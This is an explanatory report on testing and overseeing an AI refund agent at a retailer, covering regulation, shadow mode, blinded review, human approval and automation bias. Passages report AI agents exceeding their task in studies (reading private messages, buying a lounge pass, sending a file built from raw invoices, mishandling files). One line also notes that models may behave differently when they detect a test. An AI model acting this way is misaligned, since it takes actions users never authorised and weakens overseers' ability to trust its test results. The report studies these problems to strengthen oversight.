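IMDA's framework recommends human approval at significant checkpoints. These can include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database that its task doesn't require. Its examples of irreversible actions include payments and messages, so an employee would have to approve nearly every refund. But the framework also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, and it notes that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale. MDDI, the responsible ministry, presents the framework as guidance in its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, so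 the retailer could set its own limits.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it leaves room for automation. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", as quoted in activemind.legal's *Article 14*. This doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. For biometric identification, however, *Article 14* forbids acting on a match until at least two people have separately verified it, except for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

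These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* lists the current dates. The article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. A private company's system in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards.

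According to the National Law Review, Annex III includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An ordinary refund process probably falls outside it. The retailer would have to recheck whether it applies before using similar software to choose job applicants or approve customers for credit.

Data protection law is more likely to affect account closures. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus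 on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments to the AI Act leave the GDPR unaffected.

Losing $1,100 in store credit and warranties could well count as a significant effect, while a delayed $60 refund probably wouldn't. Adding an employee who approves everything may not solve the problem. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud flag that employees always follow might count as the decision to close the account.

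### Should any ceiling be permanent?

The best argument for permanent ceilings is that some steps will never produce enough evidence to justify removing the ceiling. To be 95% confident that the error rate for closures is below 0.17%, the retailer would need about 1,800 closures in a row without an error. At five closures a month, that would take 30 years, and the model would have changed many times by then. Keeping closures in approval mode costs the retailer only $10 a month for reviews.

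A fixed ceiling also keeps the retailer from dropping approval too soon. After a year without a mistake, a manager under pressure to cut costs could easily conclude that approval was a waste of time, but 60 correct closures are too few to test for an error rate of one in 600. Some customers will want a person to answer for a decision that shuts them out, even if the system makes fewer mistakes than the staff.

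One argument against a ceiling on autonomy is that human reviewers may not catch the system's mistakes. IMDA warns that reviewers may trust an automated system too much, known as automation bias, or tire of constant alerts. If employees approve everything, a ceiling adds delay and gives a false impression of safety. More mandatory approvals could make this worse by spreading reviewers' attention more thinly. Another argument is that if the system eventually made far fewer mistakes than people, requiring human decisions would harm some customers whom the system would have treated correctly.

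Dayos sets a ceiling that bars the agent from the riskiest 10% of requests for now, but plans to reconsider specific actions as safeguards improve. This is sensible as long as the safeguards reliably stop errors or reduce the harm they cause. A long run of successes by the agent shouldn't be enough on its own to raise the ceiling, because the ceiling exists for errors too rare or too severe for that record to rule out.

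The retailer could reduce the harm by splitting the closure step into a suspension and a closure. A 48-hour suspension that left store credit and warranties intact would do an honest customer much less damage than a closure. The retailer could let the system suspend accounts by itself once it had performed well enough, which would stop a thief faster than waiting for an employee. Closures would stay in approval mode.

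## Shadow mode: comparing proposals with human decisions

The retailer set those levels before trying its system on any live requests. Shadow mode, in which the system's proposals have no effect, provides the first evidence of how often the system would be wrong.

### How to run the comparison

For any of the refund steps, the retailer could proceed like this:

1. Send each live case to the system when an employee receives it, with the same records.
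2. Block every tool that could change a record, move money or send a message.
3. Hide the system's proposals from the employees who decide the cases.
4. Log the proposal and the employee's decision, along with the information available for each at the time.
5. Give the cases where they differ to a reviewer who doesn't know which decision came from the system.

As in decision mining, information that arrives after the employee's decision can make the comparison misleading. For example, a system that processes the day's requests overnight may have records that the employee didn't have.

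Blocking a tool can also change how the agent behaves. If the payment tool returns an error, the agent may try again or look for another way to pay, which it wouldn't do if the payment had gone through. A stand-in tool that records the attempt and returns an ordinary confirmation avoids this. Even lookups can have side effects. Opening a customer's message may mark it as read, and an employee might then overlook it.

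Showing employees the agent's proposals might save them time, but it makes their decisions a weaker test of the agent, because they may simply accept what they see. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes an agent that audits waybills, the documents that accompany shipped goods. The agent provides reference answers, and human auditors still review every case. The paper treats this review as a free source of correct answers, but auditors who have seen the agent's answer may just be repeating it.

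*Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how copying can make the agreement rate misleading. One agent makes a proposal and three others review it, and each is right 90% of the time when it judges alone. If the reviewers don't copy, all three agree with the proposal in 69.1% of cases, and the majority decision is wrong in 3.52%. If they copy heavily, all three agree in 91.2% of cases, but the majority is wrong in 9.64%.

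In a version with only one reviewer, a reviewer who copies the proposal can produce exactly the same results as one who independently tends to make the same mistakes. The two can be distinguished only when the reviewer judges without seeing the proposal. This is a good reason to hide the proposals, although it comes from a calculation about agents, not an experiment with employees.

Hiding the system's proposals creates a problem if the system seems to have caught a serious mistake. Suppose an employee has decided to close an account that the system would keep open. Once both decisions are in the log, a supervisor can check the case before the closure takes effect without spoiling the comparison. With five closures a month, the retailer can easily handle these checks.

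The log should record each proposal when the system makes it. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to running AI agents in software projects, advises against reconstructing predictions from logs later. It also recommends recording whether each correction came from a person or from other software, and whether that source is trustworthy. The retailer should also log the version of the model and its instructions, because results from an older version may not apply to a newer one.

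### Replay, previews and live trials

A replay is one of several tests that resemble shadow mode. The system decides old cases, and the team compares its answers with what staff did at the time. A replay can cover a year of refunds overnight, but the old records may be tidier than live ones or include information that arrived after the original decision. In medicine, shadow mode is called a silent trial, and *AI as an intervention*, a paper on medical AI, treats silent trials separately from methods that evaluate a model on past data.

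A previewed write is a change that the system has prepared but not made. GitHub calls this "staged" mode. Project maintainers can check whether the proposed changes are reasonable, but they see the proposal before making up their own minds, which shadow mode is supposed to prevent.

GitHub uses "shadow evaluation" for a different kind of test, in which the agent writes to a safe target instead of the live system. This can reveal faults in permissions, or duplicate changes when two runs overlap. For the retailer, the equivalent would be a copy of the payment system with no money in it. Shadow mode might reveal that the agent would pay the wrong customer, but the retailer would need the copy to find out that the agent pays twice when the connection times out.

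In a live trial, or canary deployment, the system's actions take effect for a small share of real cases. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this sequence for testing and deploying safety-critical systems: held-out scenarios, simulated stress tests, replay in a digital copy of the system, shadow mode, a canary deployment and finally full deployment.

| Test | Cases | What happens to the output | What it mainly tests |
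|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old | The team compares it with past decisions | Decisions on recorded data |
| Previewed write | Live | A person inspects it before any change | Whether a proposal looks reasonable |
| Shadow mode | Live | The system logs it out of the deciders' sight | Decisions on live data |
| Writing to a copy | Live or realistic | It changes a copy of the system | Whether the tools work correctly |
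| Live trial | A few live cases | It takes effect | Decisions and their consequences |

### Earlier use in cars and hospitals

Shadow mode is older than today's AI agents. In October 2016, *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that Tesla would run self-driving software in "shadow mode" in its new cars to learn when the software might have avoided or caused accidents if it had been driving. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla says that features in shadow mode run in the background without operating the car's controls, so that the company can compare them with how people drive.

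Tesla also uses shadow mode to find useful training data. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits the company with first proposing this for mass-produced cars. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Tesla's engineers wrote more than 200 triggers that detect discrepancies, for example in the predicted speed or position of a nearby object. They retrain the software and put it back into shadow mode. A refund team could use disagreements with staff in the same way, though some of the earlier evidence would no longer apply to the improved system.

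Medicine has better published evidence of what this kind of test can catch. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. In the trial, from August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions while doctors treated patients as usual without seeing the predictions.

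On a random fifth of the original data, the model had an AUC of 0.90. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the silent trial, with 523 kidneys, the AUC fell to 0.50. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney, so it missed none that needed surgery. A team that counted only missed cases would not have noticed the problem.

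The new patients were younger and more often had the problem on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. After the researchers retrained the model on both sets, it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. Testing on more of the old images wouldn't have revealed this, because they were all JPEGs. A refund system could fail in a similar way if the retailer tested it on typed complaints and customers then sent photographs of handwritten notes.

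The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery. They therefore treated the surgeon's decision as the right answer, so a model that predicted every unnecessary operation would have scored well.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent deployment that could check predictions against outcomes instead of human decisions. For six months in 2024, a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the researchers compared its predictions with the actual stays. Doctors' decisions still affect when a patient goes home, but no doctor had to agree with the prediction. The retailer has a few such outcomes too, such as when a parcel reported lost later turns up in the warehouse.

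Silent trials still have no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which summarises a review led by its researchers. They found huge variation in how hospitals run the trials and measure the results, and some trials used measures with no clinical value. One of the reviewers, Melissa McCradden, also worked on the kidney study and wants silent trials to become mandatory. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues found only 18 studies that met their criteria for evidence on medical AI after development. They describe shadow-mode evaluation as increasingly popular but "conceptually unsettled".

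### Why agreement isn't accuracy

The easiest result to report from shadow mode is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the system and the employee made the same decision. If employees are right with probability h, the system is right with probability s and their errors are independent, the agreement rate on yes-or-no decisions is

hs + (1 − h)(1 − s)

The first term covers the cases that both get right, and the second covers the cases that both get wrong. If both are right 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of cases (0.9025 + 0.0025). They would also agree on 90.5% if the employee were perfect and the system were right only 90.5% of the time. In 10,000 cases, the retailer would see 950 disagreements either way, but the system would have made 500 errors in the first situation and 950 in the second.

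| Employees right | System right | Errors | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Independent | 90.5% |
| 100% | 90.5% | Only the system's | 90.5% |
| 95% | 100% | Only the employees' | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | Always on the same cases | 100% |

A manager who required 97% agreement before promoting the step would reject the perfect system in the third row and accept the one in the fourth, which is wrong in 10% of cases. The fourth row is an extreme case, but a system built from past decisions can share some of the staff's mistakes, and each shared mistake counts as a success in the agreement rate.

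High agreement is also easy to reach when most cases have the same answer. If staff approve 950 of 1,000 claims, a system that approves every claim without reading it will agree with them 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side approves. For the system that approves everything, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.95, so kappa is zero. A second system might approve 910 of the claims that staff approved and refuse 40 of the 50 that they refused. It also agrees with staff 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0.59.

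Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the deciders' accuracy. For the two deciders who are each right 95% of the time with independent errors, kappa is 0.81 if half of the claims are valid, but 0.45 if 95% are valid. A fixed target for kappa would therefore be harder to reach at some steps than at others. Kappa also can't show which decider is right when they disagree, because it treats both alike.

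### Blinded review of disagreements

To find out which decision was right, the retailer needs a third opinion from someone who doesn't know which one came from the system. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for studies that test language models on medical questions, explains that reviewers' beliefs about AI can unconsciously affect their ratings. Removing the names may not be enough, because a model's writing style can reveal which answers are the AI's. The checklist suggests asking reviewers whether they could identify them.

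For refunds, the retailer can put both decisions into the same short form, with an outcome, an amount and a reason from a fixed list, and show them to reviewers in random order. If reviewers can still identify the system's decisions much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

Reviewers asked which of two decisions is better have to choose one even when both are wrong. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes a design that avoids this. Ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits. For each visit, they saw one list of diagnoses and orders from one of two models or the original clinician, without knowing its source. They marked the items they disagreed with and added anything missing. This takes longer than choosing the better decision, but it also catches omissions.

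The reviewer should see some cases where the system and the employee agreed. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, included such cases when it compared two automated ways of grading agents' work. Human reviewers judged 27 disagreements between the graders and a matched set of cases where the graders had agreed. They sided with one grader in 25 of the 27 disagreements. But each disagreement was over a problem that only that grader had flagged, so the disagreements couldn't show what it had missed.

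Here is how this might work for the retailer's investigations. In an invented month of shadow mode, the agent and the staff decide the same 1,000 claims:

| | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Staff paid | 630 | 70 |
| Staff refused | 50 | 250 |

The agent and the staff agree on 880 of 1,000 claims (88%). A blinded reviewer judges the 120 disagreements and sides with the agent in 72 and with the staff in 48. The reviewer also checks 110 of the agreed claims at random and finds four that both got wrong. At that rate, about 32 of the 880 agreed claims are wrong, so the agent made about 80 errors (48 + 32) and the staff about 104 (72 + 32).

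The agent is right about 92% of the time, which is better than its 88% agreement rate suggests. If the retailer had not checked claims on which the agent and the human agreed, it would have counted only 48 errors and overestimated the agent's accuracy at 95%. The estimate of 32 errors among those claims is uncertain because it is based on only four observed errors. The 230 reviews took 15 minutes and cost $10 each, for a total of $2,300.

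The reviewer can be wrong too. A supervisor who wrote the informal rules that staff follow will tend to side with the staff, even in a blinded review. Having a second reviewer judge some of the same claims would show how often reviewers disagree.

### The home-care scheduling study

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, October 2026), a study of scheduling in home care, used a blinded reviewer in this way. When an agency needs to fill a shift, software decides whether to ask each caregiver, sometimes for up to 1,000 caregivers at once. The live system uses GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. Wang trained an even cheaper model, based on Qwen3-8B, to imitate 11,621 of the live system's recorded decisions.

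On 880 other recorded cases, the new model made the same decision as the production model 91.3% of the time and differed in 77 cases. A professional scheduler then judged all 77 disagreements and 115 of the agreements without knowing what either model had decided. The scheduler sided with the new model in 48 of the disagreements and with the production model in 29. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

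The new model was a little more accurate overall, at 88.8% compared with 86.6%, but the two made different kinds of errors:

| Measured against the scheduler's judgment | Production decisions | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected caregivers the scheduler would approve | 9.8% | 2.4% |
| Approved caregivers the scheduler would reject | 19.9% | 27.3% |

When Wang treated the production decisions as correct, the rate of wrong approvals hardly differed between the models. The increase appeared only in the comparison with the scheduler's judgment.

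Whether the new model is better depends on how much harm each type of error does. The published rates imply that, over the 880 cases, it made about 42 fewer wrong rejections and 23 more wrong approvals. If a wrong approval does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the old system is preferable despite the 48 to 29 result in the new model's favor. A ratio of 1.8 is plausible, because a wrongly approved caregiver might be unsuitable for the client, while a wrongly rejected one doesn't get the offer.

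The same rates imply that both models were wrong in about 70 of the 803 cases where they agreed. That is more errors than either model made in the cases where they disagreed, and reviewing only the disagreements would have missed all of these shared errors.

The study is a useful model for judging shadow-mode results, but it wasn't a shadow-mode test. Both sets of decisions came from AI models, and the new model worked on recorded cases. Only one scheduler judged the decisions. Wang notes that people generally contact fewer caregivers than the models do, even when every caregiver is suitable, so the scheduler may have marked some approvals wrong out of habit.

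The production model was also inconsistent. When Wang ran it again on 150 of its own recorded cases, it gave the same answer only 72.7% of the time. People vary too, so the retailer should give some claims to two employees separately before it sets a target for agreement with staff. If they agree with each other on only 85% of investigations, a system that agrees with them on 88% may gain little from imitating them more closely.

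### A false alarm on the first day

Shadow mode can expose simple faults long before there are enough cases to measure accuracy. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor for a group of AI agents that write digests and analyses. It looks for output that reads well but conceals an error, such as an analysis of a crisis that an agent had invented from an error page. In shadow mode, the monitor's warnings appeared in a daily report but didn't lower quality scores or alert anyone.

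One of the monitor's rules flags filler text that is repeated several times. On the first production run, it raised a false alarm about star ratings, which roughly ten sources repeated for legitimate reasons. In live operation, this false alarm would have recurred every day. Wu corrected the rule on the day of that first run, and the monitor then ran in shadow mode for 26 days without another warning.

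Before looking at those results, Wu had written down three conditions for turning the monitor on. No recurring false alarm could remain uncorrected, quiet days had to cost almost nothing, and the monitor had to have either caught a real problem or raised no warnings at all. The last condition allowed the monitor to go live without any evidence that it could catch a live problem. It did go live, and it raised no warnings on the 12 days for which there are records. Wu doesn't claim 100% precision for this period, because there were no warnings to judge. In earlier tests, the monitor had caught all six known kinds of error but none of four new ones.

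Checking the setup turned up two more faults. The program that started the monitor never loaded the file containing the mode setting, so switching the monitor to live operation would have had no effect. For about two months, automated tests had also been adding invented failures to the monitor's real records. A retailer could have the opposite, far more dangerous fault, in which a system that everyone believes is in shadow mode can still make payments. Someone should compare the system's proposed payments with the bank records on the first day.

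One person built and runs this system and wrote the report on it, with help from Anthropic's Claude. The monitor also doesn't decide cases, so the study can't show how well shadow mode would measure a refund agent's accuracy.

### What shadow mode can't test

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes shadow mode as passive, because the existing controller still acts. In a process with several decisions, the employee's action therefore determines what happens next. Suppose a customer reports a missing parcel. The agent proposes asking for a photo of the doorstep, but the employee phones the courier, who finds the parcel. Nobody learns what the photo would have shown or what the agent would have done with it.

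In shadow mode, an agent can still choose which of the retailer's records to look up, because looking something up needn't change anything. But it can't ask a customer a question or change a record, so once it needs to do either, shadow mode can test only its next decision in the situation the employee has created.

Shadow mode can understate an agent's error rate because each decision starts from a situation created by an employee. Suppose an investigation takes five decisions, and the agent gets 5% of them wrong under these conditions. In 1,000 investigations, shadow mode would show about 250 wrong decisions. Working alone, the agent would have to continue from its own mistakes. If it got 30% of decisions wrong after its first mistake in a case, the total would be about 370.

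Tesla's original aim has the same problem. If the software would have changed lanes but the driver didn't, the car is soon somewhere the software wouldn't have taken it, so engineers have to estimate whether the software would have avoided a later accident.

Customers never react to the proposals either. The retailer can check that a draft letter gives the correct date, but not whether customers would understand it. It also can't find out how quickly dishonest customers would learn to fool the system, because employees still decide their claims.

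For the same reason, shadow mode can't show whether the system would improve the process. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* makes this point about medicine. A silent evaluation can reveal that data arrive late or that alerts are too numerous to handle, but only a study in which clinicians see the output can show whether it helps them or their patients. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly recommends shadow deployments for high-risk uses, and limited rollouts with stopping rules for features that directly influence what people do.

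Some important cases may not occur during the test. In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose a 90-day plan for introducing an agent at a smaller company, with days 46 to 70 for building a prototype and running it in shadow mode. They expect this to reveal missing data, unreliable connections between systems and unnecessary escalations, which seems reasonable, though the plan comes without field results. In 25 days, the retailer would see only about four account closures, and a spring test would miss the Christmas returns. The team can fill such gaps with old or invented cases but should report those results separately from the live ones.

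A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so the cases and stand-in tools should look as much like the live ones as possible.

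## Human approval as a safeguard and as evidence

Once a step has done well in shadow mode, the retailer can move it to approval mode. The employee's review then stops wrong actions and leaves a record of how often the system needed correcting. A manager may later use that record to argue that the step no longer needs approval.

The two jobs conflict. When employees correct very little, the system may be good or the employees may not be looking closely. If they reject only wrong proposals, the correction rate is the error rate multiplied by the catch rate. Employees who correct 1.2% of 10,000 proposals could be in any of these situations:

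| Error rate | Catch rate | Corrections | Wrong actions that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 100% | 120 | 0 |
| 2% | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| 6% | 20% | 120 | 480 |
| 12% | 10% | 120 | 1,080 |

If these were $60 refunds, wrong payments in the last row would total $64,800 a month, but the manager would see the same 120 corrections as in the first row.

### Deciding after seeing the answer

Approval mode also changes what a disagreement means, because employees now see the proposal before they decide. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring.

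In the invented month of shadow mode, the agent and the staff disagreed on 120 of 1,000 investigations. Suppose the retailer moves investigations to approval mode and staff reject only 30 of the next 1,000 proposals. Agreement has risen from 88% to 97%, even if the agent and the mix of claims haven't changed. Some of that increase is welcome, because the blinded reviewer sided with the agent in 72 of the 120 disagreements. But the agent was wrong in the other 48, so with the same agent and mix of claims, staff are now approving at least 18 wrong proposals that they would have decided correctly by themselves.

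According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias, the excessive trust that IMDA warns about, also leads people to discount information that contradicts the system. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws, summarises earlier research on the two kinds of mistake this causes, errors of commission and errors of omission. An employee makes the first kind by approving a wrong payment because the system proposed it, and the second by overlooking a suspicious claim because the system didn't flag it.

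Complacency is a closely related problem, in which people monitor an automated system too little and miss its failures. Researchers had usually treated the two problems separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a joint explanation based on attention. Complacency occurred when people were also doing manual tasks that competed with the automated one for their attention. An employee who approves refunds between phone calls is in a similar position.

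People also tend to watch reliable systems less closely. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people noticed more failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. The retailer therefore can't assume the catch rate will stay the same as the system improves. If the error rate fell from 4% to 2% but the catch rate fell from 80% to 60%, wrong actions would take effect in 0.8% of cases, the same share as before.

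### Experiments with AI advice

Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan, in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial had no group without advice, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

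In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts made estimates with and without AI advice, which makes it easier to see who was misled. They had to judge whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. Those 38 are about 7% of all the assessments, but an expert could be misled only when their own estimate was right and the AI was wrong, so the rate among such cases must have been higher.

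*Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

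Other research suggests that experts may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. The evidence for bias was much weaker in studies where experts did their usual kind of work, and these included all four that found no bias. The retailer's employees know the returns policy and handle refunds for a living, so they may do better than online workers. But they also face far more cases than the experts in a typical experiment.

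### How people handle agents' requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. Most of these requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were clearly willing to say no, though some may have just wanted a different plan.

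Anthropic also had a research vendor test people's attention directly. In coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the vendor replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic published the result while replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default for many customers, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the weaknesses of human review.

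Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they increasingly let it run without approving each action. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This may be a sensible change from approving everything to stepping in when something looks wrong. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. A manager should therefore be careful about treating a long run of approvals as a reason to give an agent more autonomy.

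Approval requests sometimes give the user too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a prompt may ask for permission to run a script without showing what the script does.

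People also approve actions whose meaning is clear. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of these seven. Some may have wanted the lounge pass, so these approvals may not all have been mistakes, but the participants spent only 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

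### The review workload

At three minutes per case, the retailer's three full-time reviewers would each check about 160 cases a day and do nothing else. If 2% of the proposals are wrong, each reviewer has to find about three errors among those 160 cases each day.

At eight seconds per case, the month's queue of 10,000 would take 22 hours instead of 500. The retailer should compare the time employees spend on each case with the time a real check takes. An employee who clears 400 claims before lunch almost certainly hasn't compared each one with the order.

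Slower reviews aren't necessarily more accurate, though. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online participants check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Total time on the task had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. When the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants, those who spent longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

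### Seeded checks

The retailer can measure the catch rate with seeded checks, by slipping proposals it knows are wrong into the ordinary queue and counting how many of them employees reject. The dangerous command in Anthropic's test was a seed, and approving it had no effect. The retailer's software would likewise have to block the payment if an employee approved a seeded refund.

Suppose the retailer adds 100 seeds a month, at a review cost of $200, and employees catch 60 of them. They also correct 120 of the 10,000 real proposals, or 1.2%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the system's true error rate is

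1.2% / 0.6 = 2%

About 200 proposals were therefore wrong, and 80 wrong payments worth $4,800 went out. With only 100 seeds, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 50% and 70%, which gives an error rate between 1.7% and 2.4%. Someone should also check the 120 corrections. If employees mistakenly refused valid refunds in 20 of them, the estimate falls to about 1.7%.

The calculation works only if seeded and real errors are equally hard to spot, and difficulty can vary a lot. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught just 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. If the retailer seeded refunds with mixed-up digits and staff caught 82% of them, it would estimate an error rate of 1.5%. But if the real errors were misread returns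 rules, and staff caught only 31% of those, the true rate would be 3.9%.

The system's own mistakes in shadow mode make more realistic seeds, once someone has changed the names and order numbers. The 48 wrong proposals from the disagreements would be too easy on their own, because staff had decided those claims correctly without help. The retailer should add claims that both the agent and the staff got wrong, such as the four that the blinded reviewer found.

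Seeding may keep employees more alert, since 100 seeds raise the share of wrong proposals in the queue from 2% to 3%, so the catch rate may fall if the retailer stops seeding. The retailer should also track how many valid refunds each employee rejects, because an employee who rejected everything would catch every seed.

Another option is to have someone decide a sample of approved cases again from scratch. This uses real errors but is expensive. If 80 errors remain among 9,880 approved refunds, re-examining 500 refunds at $10 each would cost $5,000 and find about four errors.

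### How poor review distorts the cost rule

Under the cost rule, the error rate below which the system should pay a $60 refund alone rises from 4.2% to 8.3% if reviewers catch 40% of errors instead of 80%. Suppose the system gets 6% of refunds wrong:

| Arrangement | Average cost per refund |
|---|---|
| Review that catches 80% of errors | $2.72 |
| Review that catches 40% of errors | $4.16 |
| No review | $3.60 |

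The retailer should keep attentive reviewers. If they become careless, removing them would save 56 cents per refund, although the system would make as many mistakes as before. Getting them to pay attention again would save $1.44 per refund. Even if that cost another 50 cents per refund, it would still be cheaper than having no review.

A manager who looks only at corrections can make a second mistake in the same direction. If employees catch 40% of errors, they correct 2.4% of proposals. If the manager takes this for the error rate, it is below even the stricter 4.2% limit, and the step looks ready for promotion. Attentive reviewers would have corrected 4.8%, which is above that limit, so the manager would have kept the reviewers.

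To avoid both mistakes, the retailer should estimate the error rate by dividing the correction rate by the measured catch rate. It should then compare this estimate with the error-rate limit for the catch rate that a well-run review could achieve.

### What might improve the reviews

One remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. Once every step reaches the highest autonomy level the retailer has set for it, about 1,125 proposals a month would still need approval: 1,000 investigations, 60 fraud flags, 60 letters about suspected fraud and five account closures. At 15 minutes each, these would take employees 281 of the 500 hours, leaving the other 219 for payments above the $100 cap.

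However, fewer requests don't necessarily make people more careful. In Yan's study, one group set rules in advance and received about 11 requests instead of 18. They blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for people who had to decide on every action. A third group, for whom a model handled some actions automatically, received 10 requests and blocked 54%. The sessions were too short to show whether fewer requests reduce the kind of fatigue that Anthropic found after 50 prompts. For the retailer, the main benefit of fewer requests is probably more time for each decision.

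Showing reviewers what an action would do also helps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks harmless, so the reviewer needs to know where the contents came from.

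They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
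| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, and a real queue would contain far fewer unsafe requests. Still, the retailer could easily put a sentence such as "This customer has already received $60 for this order" above the approval button. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the action can be undone.

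Requiring reasons only for rejections can backfire. When Beck and colleagues made participants supply the correct value for any figure they rejected, the participants let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The retailer could ask for a short reason for both approvals and rejections, so that approving a claim isn't easier, though the experiment didn't test this.

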